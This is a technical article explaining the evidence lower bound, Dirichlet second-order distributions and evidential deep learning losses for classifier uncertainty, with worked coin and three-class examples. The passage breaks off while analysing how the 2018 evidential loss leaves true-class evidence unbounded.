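# Variational inference and the evidence lower bound as a basis for uncertainty in classification

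## What is predictive uncertainty, and what does the evidence lower bound do?

Variational inference is a method for approximating probability distributions that are too difficult to compute exactly. It searches a family of simpler distributions for the one closest to the target by maximising a score called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. The same bound can be used to train neural networks that classify images, texts or medical scans. Such a classifier outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities, and the width of that distribution is used to measure uncertainty.

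Researchers disagree about whether the width should have that role. Tang, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, derive a training loss from the bound and argue that it keeps a network from becoming overconfident. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, report doubts about the wider group of methods that includes this one, namely that the uncertainty these networks learn may not vanish even with unlimited data.

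### What a single probability vector leaves out

An ordinary classifier ends in a softmax, a function that exponentiates K raw scores, one per class, and divides each result by the sum of the results. This gives K positive numbers that add up to one, which people usually interpret as the probabilities of the K labels. An output of (0.5, 0.5) for an image gives each of two labels a probability of one half, but it doesn't show how much data those probabilities are based on.

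One coin is tossed twice and comes up heads once. Another is tossed 2,000 times and comes up heads 1,000 times. The best estimate of the chance of heads is 0.5 for both, so a bettor should accept the same odds on the next toss of either coin. However, the second record is much stronger evidence that the coin is close to fair, because a badly bent coin could easily give one head in two tosses but would almost never give 1,000 in 2,000. The error of such an estimate falls in proportion to 1/√n for n tosses, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) notes, so the estimate from the longer record is about thirty times more precise.

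Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, repeat a similar example from weather forecasting. A forecaster can be very sure that the chance of rain is 50%, or can estimate it at 20% but be very unsure of that estimate because they lack data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman concede that the difference sometimes doesn't matter, since someone who must pick a label now may gain nothing from knowing the source of the uncertainty. It matters when there is another option, such as declining to answer or collecting more data on the uncertain cases.

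The two sources of doubt are called aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, as in a coin toss. Epistemic uncertainty comes from ignorance. In Hüllermeier and Waegeman's example, a person who knows no Swahili is as unsure whether "kichwa" means "head" or "tail" as they are about a coin toss, but they can resolve the doubt with a dictionary. For a classifier, write η(x) for the true class probabilities at input x. Aleatoric uncertainty is the doubt about the label that would remain for someone who knew η(x), and epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of η(x) itself. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds together, adds that epistemic uncertainty should shrink as training data grow, an expectation that much of the later argument relies on.

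The border between irreducible and epistemic uncertainty depends on what is measured. Classes that overlap on one measurement may separate cleanly once a second is available, and uncertainty that looked irreducible then disappears. Haußmann and colleagues count as epistemic the uncertainty that comes from the finite size of the dataset, from accidents of training such as the random starting weights, from a model family that cannot represent the truth, and from inputs unlike anything in the training set, known as out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. More data of the same kind reduces the uncertainty due to dataset size, but not the uncertainty due to the model family or OOD inputs.

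Some authors would drop the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty altogether. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) finds contradictions in it. *Position* (2025) argues that current methods of estimating epistemic uncertainty are incomplete, and reports the criticism that practical estimates of the two kinds can be strongly correlated. The first paper still accepts that uncertainty which resolves with new data can be thought of as epistemic, and a classifier can be tested against that criterion alone.

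### The Dirichlet distribution

One way to record ignorance about a probability vector is to put a probability distribution over the vector, which researchers call a second-order distribution. For classification the usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution. Write π = (π₁, …, π_K) for a vector of class probabilities. The Dirichlet has one positive concentration parameter α_k per class, and its density is

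Dir(π; α) = [Γ(S) / (Γ(α₁) ⋯ Γ(α_K))] × π₁^(α₁−1) ⋯ π_K^(α_K−1), with S = α₁ + … + α_K.

Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers; the bracket only makes the density integrate to one. If every α_k equals 1 the density is flat, and all probability vectors are equally likely. With two classes the Dirichlet is the same thing as the Beta distribution. The sum S is the total concentration. Its role shows in the mean and variance:

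E[π_k] = m_k = α_k / S

Var[π_k] = m_k (1 − m_k) / (S + 1)

Doubling every parameter leaves the mean where it was and cuts the variance roughly in half once S is large. The Dirichlet can therefore hold the odds and the confidence in those odds separately, which a softmax vector cannot. (Notation varies. Some papers write α₀ for the sum, a symbol that below stands for the prior concentration, meaning the parameters assumed before any label arrives.)

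The Dirichlet also makes Bayes' rule easy to apply. Suppose the prior is Dir(α₀) and we observe n_k labels of each class k. Given π, the probability of those labels is π₁^(n₁) ⋯ π_K^(n_K). Multiplying this by the prior density adds the exponents, so the posterior is also a Dirichlet, with parameters α₀,k + n_k. Learning from labels therefore only requires counting them by class. Statisticians call a prior conjugate when the posterior belongs to the same family. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, 2021) sets out the full calculation.

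For the coins, a flat prior Dir(1, 1) becomes Dir(2, 2) after two tosses and Dir(1001, 1001) after 2,000. Both distributions have mean 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.224 and 0.011. The probability that the coin's chance of heads lies between 0.45 and 0.55 is about 15% under the first distribution and more than 99.99% under the second.

Haußmann and colleagues plot the same process for a source that emits ones with probability 0.35. The posterior is still close to the prior after one observation and has concentrated on 0.35 after 10,000. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem describes what happens as the number of observations N grows. If the model is correctly specified and meets some regularity conditions, the posterior approaches a normal curve around the maximum-likelihood estimate, its width shrinks as 1/√N, and the prior's influence fades. A Bayesian posterior over a fixed unknown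 should behave this way, so it is fair to hold a network to the same standard if its output is called a posterior.

To make a classifier output Dirichlet distributions, one only has to change its last layer to produce K positive concentration parameters instead of a softmax vector. Evidential deep learning (EDL) trains one network to do this, so that a single pass yields both a prediction and an uncertainty score. Ulmer and colleagues tried it on petal measurements from three iris species. For a test point in the region where two species overlap, the network put its density between those two. For a point in an empty region, about equally far from all three species, the density was almost flat. This behaviour is desirable, but they warn that the usual way of training neural networks does nothing to encourage it. The loss function has to do that, and the ELBO is one candidate.

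### Deriving the bound

For the coins, counting gives the exact posterior. An image classifier rarely receives the same image twice, so it has almost nothing to count and needs an approximation instead.

Put generally, there is an observed quantity y and an unobserved quantity z. The unobserved quantity may be the class probabilities for one input, or it may be all the weights of a network. A model supplies a prior p(z) and a likelihood p(y | z), and Bayes' rule gives the posterior

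p(z | y) = p(y | z) p(z) / p(y), where p(y) = ∫ p(y | z) p(z) dz.

The denominator is the marginal likelihood, the probability of the observation after averaging over everything unknown. It is often hard to compute. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) shows that for a model that sorts n data points into K clusters, the time needed to compute it grows as K^n.

Variational inference replaces the integral with a search. It fixes a family of tractable distributions q(z) and looks for the member closest to the posterior, measuring distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

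KL(q ‖ p) = E_q[log q(z) − log p(z)]

This divergence is the average log ratio of the two densities, with the average taken under q. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the distributions coincide. It is not symmetric: using natural logarithms, the divergence from (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5) is 0.368, and in the opposite direction it is 0.511. Variational inference puts the approximation first, so the divergence is large when q places mass where the posterior has hardly any, but can stay small when q misses part of the posterior. Blei and colleagues note that the method therefore generally underestimates the posterior variance, which is tolerable for many purposes but a problem when the variance is the quantity of interest.

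As it stands the search cannot run, because the target p(z | y) contains the unknown p(y). The derivation of the bound gets around this. Write out the divergence from q to the posterior:

KL(q(z) ‖ p(z | y)) = E_q[log q(z)] − E_q[log p(z | y)]

By Bayes' rule, log p(z | y) = log p(z, y) − log p(y). The last term does not involve z, so averaging over z leaves it unchanged:

KL(q(z) ‖ p(z | y)) = E_q[log q(z)] − E_q[log p(z, y)] + log p(y)

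Now define ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(z, y)] − E_q[log q(z)], which contains only known densities, and rearrange:

log p(y) = ELBO(q) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z | y))

Since the divergence cannot be negative, the ELBO can never exceed the log marginal likelihood, and that is the reason for its name. Splitting the joint density p(z, y) into likelihood times prior gives the form that training code uses:

ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(y | z)] − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z))

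Two KL divergences are easy to confuse here. The divergence from q to the prior is part of the bound, and software can usually compute it. The divergence from q to the exact posterior is the gap between the bound and the log marginal likelihood, and is usually unknown.

A small example in which every term can be computed illustrates the identity. A bag holds a fair coin and a bent coin that lands heads 80% of the time. Someone draws one at random, tosses it and gets heads. Here z is the coin drawn and y is the observed result, heads. The marginal likelihood is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65, and its natural logarithm is −0.431. The exact posterior probability that the coin is fair is 0.385. The table compares three choices of q.

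| q(fair), q(bent) | Expected log-likelihood | KL to prior | ELBO | KL to exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | −0.458 | 0 | −0.458 | 0.027 |
| 0.385, 0.615 | −0.404 | 0.027 | −0.431 | 0 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | −0.270 | 0.368 | −0.638 | 0.207 |

The last two columns add up to −0.431 in every row. The bottom row has the highest likelihood term for the single head but the worst bound, because near-certainty that the coin is bent increases the divergence from the prior by more than it increases the likelihood term. A loss with only the likelihood term would be lowest for this row.

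Raising the bound improves the approximation because the left-hand side of the identity, log p(y), does not depend on q. With the model fixed, every gain in the ELBO is therefore an equal reduction in the distance from q to the exact posterior. The bound is tight, meaning equal to log p(y), when q is the exact posterior, which the search can reach only if the chosen family contains it. If training also adjusts the prior or the likelihood, log p(y) changes too, and a higher bound may reflect a better model, a better approximation or both. Comparing two models by their bounds is therefore risky. Blei and colleagues say that it sometimes works in practice but has no justification in theory.

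A tight bound means only that q matches the model's posterior under the chosen prior and likelihood. If the model is wrong about how the labels arise, optimising q will reproduce that error.

These ideas are older than deep learning. Blei and colleagues trace the first variational procedure to a 1987 paper by Peterson and Anderson on a neural network, followed in 1993 by Hinton and Van Camp's algorithm for a similar network. The early literature derived the bound through Jensen's inequality, which gives the same formula but does not show how far the bound is from the log evidence.

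### One network for every input

Classical variational inference fits a separate approximate posterior q for each data point. This is impractical for a classifier, which must handle new inputs after training. Amortised inference instead trains one function, usually a neural network, that maps any input to the parameters of its q. The search happens during training, so each new input needs only one pass through the network.

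Using one shared function to compute every posterior can reduce accuracy. In *Amortized Variational Inference*, Margossian and Blei (2023) prove that a shared function cannot produce every combination of posteriors that separate fits can. If two data points are identical, the function must return the same answer for both, while separate fits can differ. This loss of accuracy is the amortisation gap. *A Tutorial on Deep Latent Variable Models of Natural Language* (2018) writes the total error of an inference network as the sum of this gap and the approximation gap, which is the distance from the exact posterior to the best member of the family. Margossian and Blei show that the amortisation gap can be avoided when each data point has its own unobserved variable and the points are linked only through shared parameters. An ideal function then exists, but the network must be flexible enough to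 represent it.

The restriction matters especially for classifiers. The observation in the bound is the label, but the network of Tang and colleagues computes its Dirichlet from the input alone, because it must work on unlabelled images. When two indistinguishable training images have different labels, the network gives both the same Dirichlet, which must serve as the approximate posterior for each.

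### Two meanings of "evidence"

The "evidence" in "evidence lower bound" is an old statistical name for the marginal likelihood p(y). Evidential deep learning instead takes the word from the Dempster–Shafer theory of belief. *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018), which gave the field its name, defines the evidence for class k as a non-negative network output e_k and sets the Dirichlet parameters to α_k = e_k + 1. Here e_k corresponds to the count n_k in the coin example, with a prior whose parameters are all 1.

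The word "evidence" refers to two unrelated quantities, sometimes in the same sentence. Tang and colleagues describe an "Evidence Lower Bound that prevents the evidence from growing excessively", where the first "evidence" is a marginal likelihood and the second is a network output. To avoid confusion, e_k denotes the class evidence here, and log p(y) denotes the log marginal likelihood.

### How researchers score uncertainty

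Some measures describe a single prediction and need no label. Vacuity is K/S under a prior of ones. It equals 1 when there is no class evidence and falls towards 0 as class evidence accumulates. Entropy, −Σ m_k log m_k, measures how evenly the mean prediction spreads over the labels, and researchers use it for total uncertainty. Mutual information is that entropy minus the average entropy of the vectors π drawn from the Dirichlet. It is the amount that one more label would be expected to reveal about π, and Haußmann and colleagues give the general quantity as the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty in classification. For a Dirichlet the average entropy has an exact formula, which Ulmer and colleagues derive:

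E[H(π)] = −Σ m_k (ψ(α_k + 1) − ψ(S + 1))

Here ψ, the digamma function, is the derivative of log Γ. On the coins the measures come out as follows.

| Record | Dirichlet | Entropy of the mean | Vacuity | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tosses | Dir(1, 1) | 0.693 | 1 | 0.193 |
| 2 tosses | Dir(2, 2) | 0.693 | 0.5 | 0.110 |
| 2,000 tosses | Dir(1001, 1001) | 0.693 | 0.001 | 0.00025 |

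Entropy is blind to the length of the record, while vacuity and mutual information both track it.

Calibration error and the Brier score compare predictions with actual labels. A classifier is calibrated if, among the cases to which it assigns probability 0.8, about 80% turn out as predicted. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the absolute difference between confidence and accuracy, weighting each bin by its size. The result depends somewhat on the choice of bins. The Brier score takes the squared difference between each class's predicted probability and the observed label (1 for the correct class, 0 for the others), sums over classes and averages over cases. Lower is better for both. A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by always predicting the overall class frequencies, but the Brier score penalises such vagueness because its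 expected value is lowest when the prediction equals the true probabilities. Both measures depend on S only through the mean, so the two coins would score the same.

OOD evaluation tests whether the uncertainty score separates OOD inputs from familiar ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so multiplying every uncertainty score by ten would not change it. FPR95, the false positive rate at 95%, sets a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs and reports the share of OOD inputs that are also accepted. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) describes another convention, which sets the threshold to catch 95% of OOD inputs and reports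 the share of familiar inputs wrongly rejected. The two numbers can differ for the same classifier, so FPR95 figures from different papers are comparable only when the papers use the same convention.

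## How is the bound written for a classifier's outputs?

To turn the general ELBO into a training loss, we must choose the unobserved quantity z, a prior for it, a likelihood for the labels and a family for q. *A Variational Dirichlet Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2018) and *Being Bayesian about Categorical Probability* (Joo, Chung and Seo, 2020) both take z to be the vector of class probabilities for a single input. They reach nearly the same loss, which the 2020 paper calls belief matching. With a Dirichlet prior and a Dirichlet q, both terms of the bound have exact formulas.

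### The model behind the loss

Chen and colleagues wanted to distinguish a composite image of a dog, a cat and a horse from a photograph of a real dog unlike any in the training set. A softmax classifier might give each animal a probability of one third in both cases, whereas a distribution over the probability vector could be narrow for the composite and wide for the unfamiliar dog.

Joo and colleagues start instead from the usual training loss, cross-entropy, which is the negative log of the probability that the softmax assigns to the correct label. They show that minimising its average over the training set amounts to matching the softmax output at each distinct image to the label frequencies recorded for that image. But almost every training image is unique, so its label frequencies come from a single label. If that label is "cat", the target is probability 1 for "cat" and 0 for every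 other class.

Belief matching replaces that target with a posterior. The model has two steps:

- The class probabilities π for an input follow the prior Dir(α₀), which is the same for every input.
- The label y follows the categorical distribution with probabilities π, so p(y | π) = π_y.

The counting rule for Dirichlet distributions gives the posterior after one label as Dir(α₀ + **y**), where the vector **y** has a 1 in the position of the observed class and 0 elsewhere.

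The prior therefore smooths the target, and Joo and colleagues compare it with label smoothing, a common technique that mixes each label with a small, fixed uniform component. With three classes and a mixing weight of 0.1, label smoothing sets the target for the labelled class to 0.933 however many labels the image has. Under a prior of ones, the exact posterior mean for that class rises from 0.5 after one label to 0.98 after 97 identical ones. The training loss matches the exact posterior only for images that occur once, because it includes the KL term for every labelled example, so each extra copy of an image adds another penalty along with another label.

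Each training example has its own class probabilities π and its own copy of the prior. *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) therefore derives this kind of loss as amortised inference in a model whose class probabilities vary across observations.

The approximate posterior q is also a Dirichlet, and the network computes its parameters from the image. If f_k(x) is the raw score, or logit, for class k, belief matching sets

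α_k(x) = exp(f_k(x)).

The exponential keeps every parameter positive and, unlike the rule α_k = e_k + 1 in evidential deep learning, allows values below 1. Chen and colleagues say only that a network outputs α, but their gradient formula contains the extra factor of α that an exponential would produce.

### Both terms in closed form

The first term of the ELBO is the expected log-likelihood, E_q[log π_y]. To compute it, start from the constant that makes the Dirichlet density integrate to one:

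B(α) = ∫ π₁^(α₁−1) ⋯ π_K^(α_K−1) dπ = Γ(α₁) ⋯ Γ(α_K) / Γ(S)

Differentiating the integral with respect to α_k brings down a factor log π_k, because the derivative of π_k^(α_k−1) is π_k^(α_k−1) log π_k. Dividing by B(α) then turns the integral into an average over the Dirichlet. The average of log π_k is therefore the derivative of log B(α), and the gamma-function form of B(α) supplies its value:

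E_q[log π_k] = ψ(α_k) − ψ(S)

Here ψ is again the digamma function. For the observed label this gives

E_q[log p(y | π)] = ψ(α_y) − ψ(S).

The second term is the KL divergence from q to the prior. The log ratio of the two densities is

log Dir(π; α) − log Dir(π; α₀) = log[B(α₀) / B(α)] + Σ (α_k − α₀,k) log π_k.

Only log π_k is random here, and its average is already known. Hence

KL(q ‖ prior) = log[B(α₀) / B(α)] + Σ (α_k − α₀,k)(ψ(α_k) − ψ(S)).

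Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, prove both identities in this form. Subtracting the divergence from the expected log-likelihood gives the whole bound for one example:

ELBO = ψ(α_y) − ψ(S) − log[B(α₀) / B(α)] − Σ (α_k − α₀,k)(ψ(α_k) − ψ(S))

No integral remains, so training needs no random samples of π. Variational methods that put a distribution over a network's weights generally must estimate the first term by sampling.

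Chen and colleagues score an input's uncertainty by the entropy of the Dirichlet density itself, rather than the entropy of its mean. The flat Dirichlet has the highest such entropy, and when the prior is flat, the KL term equals that maximum minus the entropy of q. Training with a flat prior therefore penalises low values of this score on every training image.

### The training step

The mean of the Dirichlet is α_k / S. Substituting the exponentiated logits gives

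E_q[π_k] = exp(f_k) / Σ exp(f_j),

which is the softmax of the logits. A belief-matching network therefore predicts labels with the same formula as an ordinary classifier, and the same architecture serves for both. What changes is the meaning of the overall level of the logits. Adding a constant c to every logit leaves the softmax as it was but multiplies S by e^c. Cross-entropy training ignores that level, and belief matching uses it to set the width of the Dirichlet.

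One training step on a batch of m labelled examples runs as follows:

1. Run the network on each input x to get K logits f₁, …, f_K.
2. Set α_k = exp(f_k) and add them to get S.
3. Evaluate ψ and log Γ at each α_k and at S.
4. Compute ψ(α_y) − ψ(S), the KL divergence to Dir(α₀), and their difference, the ELBO.
5. Average the ELBO over the batch, reverse its sign to get a loss, and update the weights by backpropagation.

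At test time there is no label, and steps 1 and 2 suffice. The softmax gives the prediction and S gives the concentration.

Step 3 evaluates each special function K + 1 times, and step 4 sums over K classes. The computation per example is therefore of order K, the same as for a softmax with cross-entropy, and is small compared with running the network. Standard software includes the special functions, for example PyTorch's *torch.digamma*. Joo and colleagues call the loss a "plug-and-play loss function" because it acts directly on the logits, so a programmer can substitute it for cross-entropy without changing the rest of the network.

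With this substitution, Joo and colleagues had difficulty training deep networks such as ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, because gradients exploded early on. To prevent this, they set the learning rate to 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of its normal value in the first five epochs, or passes through the data, and rescaled any gradient whose norm exceeded 1.

### Three classes and one label

With K = 3, a prior of Dir(1, 1, 1) and an image with label 1, the exact posterior is Dir(2, 1, 1). The calculation is easy by hand because the digamma function satisfies ψ(n + 1) = ψ(n) + 1/n, so its values at two whole numbers differ by a sum of reciprocals.

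Suppose that the network outputs α = (2, 1, 1), for which S = 4. The expected log-likelihood is

ψ(2) − ψ(4) = −(1/2 + 1/3) = −0.833.

For the KL divergence, B(α₀) = 1/2 and B(α) = 1/6, so the log ratio is log 3. Only the first class's parameter differs from its prior value, and it contributes 1 × (−0.833). The divergence is 1.099 − 0.833 = 0.265, and the ELBO is −0.833 − 0.265 = −1.099, which is log(1/3).

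Suppose the network outputs (10, 1, 1). The expected log-likelihood rises to −(1/10 + 1/11) = −0.191, but the divergence from the prior rises to log 55 − 9 × 0.191 = 2.289, so the ELBO falls to −2.480. The table adds two more outputs, with each entry rounded separately.

| α | Mean probability of label 1 | Expected log-likelihood | KL to prior | ELBO | KL to exact posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
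| (1, 1, 1) | 0.333 | −1.500 | 0 | −1.500 | 0.401 |
| (2, 1, 1) | 0.500 | −0.833 | 0.265 | −1.099 | 0 |
| (4, 2, 2) | 0.500 | −0.760 | 0.576 | −1.335 | 0.237 |
| (10, 1, 1) | 0.833 | −0.191 | 2.289 | −2.480 | 1.381 |

The bound is tight in the second row, (2, 1, 1), where q equals the exact posterior. Changing q to (10, 1, 1) lowers the bound by 1.38 nats (natural-log units). Cross-entropy ranks the two the other way because it depends only on the mean probability of the label. Its loss is 0.693 for (2, 1, 1) and 0.182 for (10, 1, 1).

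The rows for (2, 1, 1) and (4, 2, 2) have identical means, so their cross-entropy is the same. The expected log-likelihood is slightly higher for (4, 2, 2), the more concentrated one. Averaging a logarithm over a wide distribution gives a lower value than taking the logarithm of the mean, so this term always increases as S grows with the mean held fixed. In this example the KL term outweighs that increase, and the bound is higher for (2, 1, 1).

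The output (10, 1, 1) is overconfident only under the model's assumptions that the image has one label and the prior is flat. If the image plainly shows a cat, a probability of 0.833 for "cat" may well be too low, and the output (2, 1, 1), where the bound is tight, gives "cat" only 0.5.

The example also helps check published formulas, some of which have a wrong sign. Ulmer and colleagues print the ELBO with the KL divergence added instead of subtracted, which would give −0.568 for (2, 1, 1). That value cannot be a lower bound on log(1/3) because it is larger than log(1/3). Joo and colleagues print a minus sign instead of a plus in the identity linking the bound to the log marginal likelihood, although their formulas for the two terms are correct.

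### The quantity being bounded is a constant

The appearance of log(1/3) in the example is no accident. The marginal likelihood averages the probability of the label over the prior:

p(y) = ∫ π_y Dir(π; α₀) dπ = α₀,y / (α₀,1 + … + α₀,K)

For a prior of ones, the marginal likelihood of a label is 1/K, where K is the number of classes, whatever the image, the label or the network's weights. Its log is −2.303 for ten classes and −6.908 for a thousand. Chen and colleagues and Joo and colleagues both justify maximising the ELBO on the grounds that this quantity does not depend on the weights.

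Training adjusts neither the prior nor the likelihood, so it can raise the ELBO only by tightening the bound, and a higher ELBO cannot reflect a better model here. Tang and colleagues describe their training as maximising the log marginal likelihood of the label, but they too fix the prior's parameters at one, so the marginal likelihood is constant and only the bound on it can rise. They also replace the categorical likelihood with a Gaussian centred on π. Multiplying a flat prior by that Gaussian does not give a Dirichlet posterior, so no output of their network can make the bound completely tight.

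In a model with p(y) = 1/K for every image, the image carries no information about the label, so exact inference for a new, unlabelled image would return the prior. All the learning about which images go with which labels happens in q, because the network has to approximate Dir(α₀ + **y**) without access to **y**. It can do so only by finding features of the image that predict the label. The quality of the predictions therefore depends on how well the network generalises, and the derivation of the bound does not guarantee that it will generalise well.

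The constant log(1/K) is also a ceiling for the training ELBO. A network reaches it on every example only if it outputs the exact posterior for each one, which requires fitting every training label. It cannot do this if two identical images have labels 1 and 2, because it gives both images the same output. In the three-class case, the best single output for the pair is (1.5, 1.5, 1), which leaves their average ELBO 0.24 nats below the ceiling.

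A prior that changes with the network's output removes the fixed ceiling on the objective. Chen and colleagues considered a flat prior too strict and also tried "preserving" priors, which copy one of the network's own parameters into the prior so that the KL term no longer constrains it. All their best results used the version that copies the parameter of the true class. For the output (10, 1, 1) and label 1, the prior is then also Dir(10, 1, 1), so the divergence is zero and the objective is −0.191 instead of −2.480. Raising the first parameter further brings the objective closer to 0, so there is no finite optimum and no penalty for overconfidence in the true class. The log marginal likelihood is no longer constant either. It is log(10/12) under this prior and rises with the first parameter.

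Chen and colleagues also added a term that increases the confidence score on real images and decreases it on adversarial images, which are altered slightly to mislead the network. Their detection results are therefore poor evidence about the ELBO with a fixed prior. Joo and colleagues kept the prior fixed and report lower test error than with a softmax, but they changed the bound in another way.

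### Small priors and exploding gradients

A prior of ones is strong when an image has only one label. The posterior mean for the labelled class is 2/(K + 1), which is 0.5 for three classes, 0.18 for ten and 0.002 for a thousand. A classifier that matched this target exactly would give the correct label these same low probabilities, so Joo and colleagues argue for a smaller prior concentration. With ten classes, setting α₀ = 0.01 for each class raises the posterior mean from 0.18 to 0.92.

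The obstacle is optimisation. Differentiating the ELBO gives

∂ELBO/∂α_k = (y_k − (α_k − α₀,k)) ψ′(α_k) − (1 − (S − S₀)) ψ′(S),

where S₀ is the sum of the prior parameters, y_k is 1 for the observed class and 0 otherwise, and ψ′ is the derivative of the digamma function. Both brackets vanish at α = α₀ + **y**, the exact posterior. Away from that point, ψ′ magnifies the error, and near zero it grows like 1/α². Joo and colleagues note that ψ′(0.01) is more than 10,000.

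The exponential reduces this growth, because the gradient with respect to a logit contains an extra factor α_k, but the growth remains severe. With three classes, a prior of 0.01 for each, and network outputs of 0.01 for all three, the gradient on the logit of the correct class is about 89. If the priors and outputs are all 1 instead, it is 1.25. Cross-entropy gives 0.67 in both cases, and its gradient on a logit cannot exceed 1 in size.

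A second difficulty is that the initialisation and normalisation layers of modern networks tend to keep logits near zero, which puts the parameters α_k near 1. A target of 0.01 requires a logit of −4.6, far from where such networks start.

Joo and colleagues tested the effect by training an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Accuracy was steady for prior concentrations between about 0.37 and 55. When they changed only the prior, gradients exploded at a concentration of about 0.14. The error rate rose markedly at about 3,000, and training broke down at still larger values.

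Their remedy was to leave the prior at ones and multiply the KL term by a weight β below 1. (They write λ for this weight and β for the prior.) The loss is then

−E_q[log p(y | π)] + β KL(q ‖ Dir(1, …, 1)).

For a single label, the weighted loss is minimised by the parameters 1 + **y**/β. Multiplying these by β gives β + **y**, the parameters of the exact posterior under a prior of β for each class. For three classes and β = 0.01, the weighted loss gives (101, 1, 1) and the small prior gives (1.01, 0.01, 0.01). Both have a mean of 0.98 for the correct class, but only the small prior pushes parameters towards zero.

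The two give equivalent predictions of the label, but their widths are very different. The total concentration is 103 in the first case and 1.03 in the second, and the standard deviation of the first class's probability is 0.014 in the first and 0.097 in the second. Joo and colleagues point out that multiplying the parameters by β after training recovers the small-prior solution. This made no difference to their own uncertainty scores, which they computed from the mean, but anyone who reads uncertainty from S has to decide whether to do it.

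The weighted objective is also no longer a lower bound on log(1/K). At (101, 1, 1) with β = 0.01 it equals −0.085, far above log(1/3). Liu and colleagues show that minimising the weighted loss still brings q closer to the posterior obtained by raising the likelihood to the power 1/β. This posterior's normalising constant does not depend on the network, so training only reduces the distance from q to a fixed target. Raising the likelihood to that power counts each label 1/β times, and 1/β is the pseudo-count ν. Joo and colleagues used β from 0.01 down to 0.0001 in their image experiments, so one label counted as 100 to 10,000 observations.

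## Which parts of evidential deep learning are heuristic, and what does the bound replace?

Belief matching follows from the bound, except for the weight β. Most evidential networks are based on a different loss, introduced by Murat Sensoy, Lance Kaplan and Melih Kandemir in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*. They combined a theory of belief, a squared error and a partial KL penalty, and justified some of these choices only by experiment. Tang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues have since tried to derive this loss from Bayesian principles, but their accounts explain some parts of it better than others.

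### The loss of 2018

Evidential deep learning starts from subjective logic, a formal system in which an opinion can include "I do not know". An opinion about K labels consists of a belief mass b_k for each label and an uncertainty mass u, and these K + 1 numbers sum to one. Sensoy and colleagues set b_k = e_k / S, which makes u the vacuity, K/S. In their ten-class example, a belief of 0.8 in the first class leaves an uncertainty of 0.2, so S is 50, the evidence for that class is 40, and the Dirichlet is Dir(41, 1, …, 1).

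Subjective logic does not require the added 1. Its general rule is α_k = e_k + W a_k, where a_k is a base rate for class k and W is the strength of the prior. Equal base rates and W = K give e_k + 1. Chen, Gao and Xu (2024), in *Revisiting Essential and Nonessential Settings of Evidential Deep Learning*, show how much the choice of W matters when there are many classes. (They are a different group from the Chen and colleagues who proposed the variational Dirichlet framework in 2018.) If a network with 100 classes outputs 100 units of evidence for one label and none for the others, that label gets a probability of only 101/200, about one half, with W = 100. With W = 2, a value that Liu and colleagues cite from later work on subjective logic, it would get 0.98.

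For the part of the loss that fits the labels, Sensoy and colleagues considered three candidates:

- log S − log α_y, the negative log of the label's mean probability
- ψ(S) − ψ(α_y), the expected cross-entropy
- E‖**y** − π‖², the expected squared error, where **y** is the label vector

The expected cross-entropy is exactly the negative of the expected log-likelihood in the bound for a categorical label. They tried it and rejected it. Both logarithmic losses, they report, produced "excessively high belief masses" and were less stable in training, and they left the explanation to future work. The squared error won on those empirical grounds. It splits into the error of the mean and the variance of the Dirichlet:

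E‖**y** − π‖² = Σ (y_k − m_k)² + Σ m_k (1 − m_k) / (S + 1)

To this they added a KL penalty, with an adjustment that they call removing the non-misleading evidence:

loss = E‖**y** − π‖² + β_t KL(Dir(α̃) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1)), where α̃ = **y** + (1 − **y**) ⊙ α.

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The formula for α̃ replaces the true class's parameter with 1 and leaves the others unchanged. If the network outputs (10, 5, 1) and the label is class 1, the penalty applies to (1, 5, 1). This mask exempts the true class from the penalty. Sensoy and colleagues wanted class evidence to shrink to zero on images that the network cannot classify correctly, without discouraging evidence for the correct class.

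The weight β_t is min(1, t/10) in epoch t, so the penalty grows to full strength over the first ten epochs. The stated reason is that a full penalty from the start could push misclassified images to the flat Dirichlet before the network could learn to classify them.

### True-class evidence has no ceiling

Suppose there are three classes, the label is class 1, and the network outputs e units of evidence for class 1 and none for the others. Then α = (1 + e, 1, 1), and the expected squared error simplifies to 10 / ((e + 3)(e + 4)). The masked vector α̃ is (1, 1, 1) whatever e is, so the penalty is zero.

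| Evidence for the true class | Vacuity | Expected squared error | Masked KL | KL on all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.833 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.265 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.064 | 0 | 2.289 |
| 99 | 0.029 | 0.00095 | 0 | 6.557 |
| 999 | 0.003 | 0.00001 | 0 | 11.126 |

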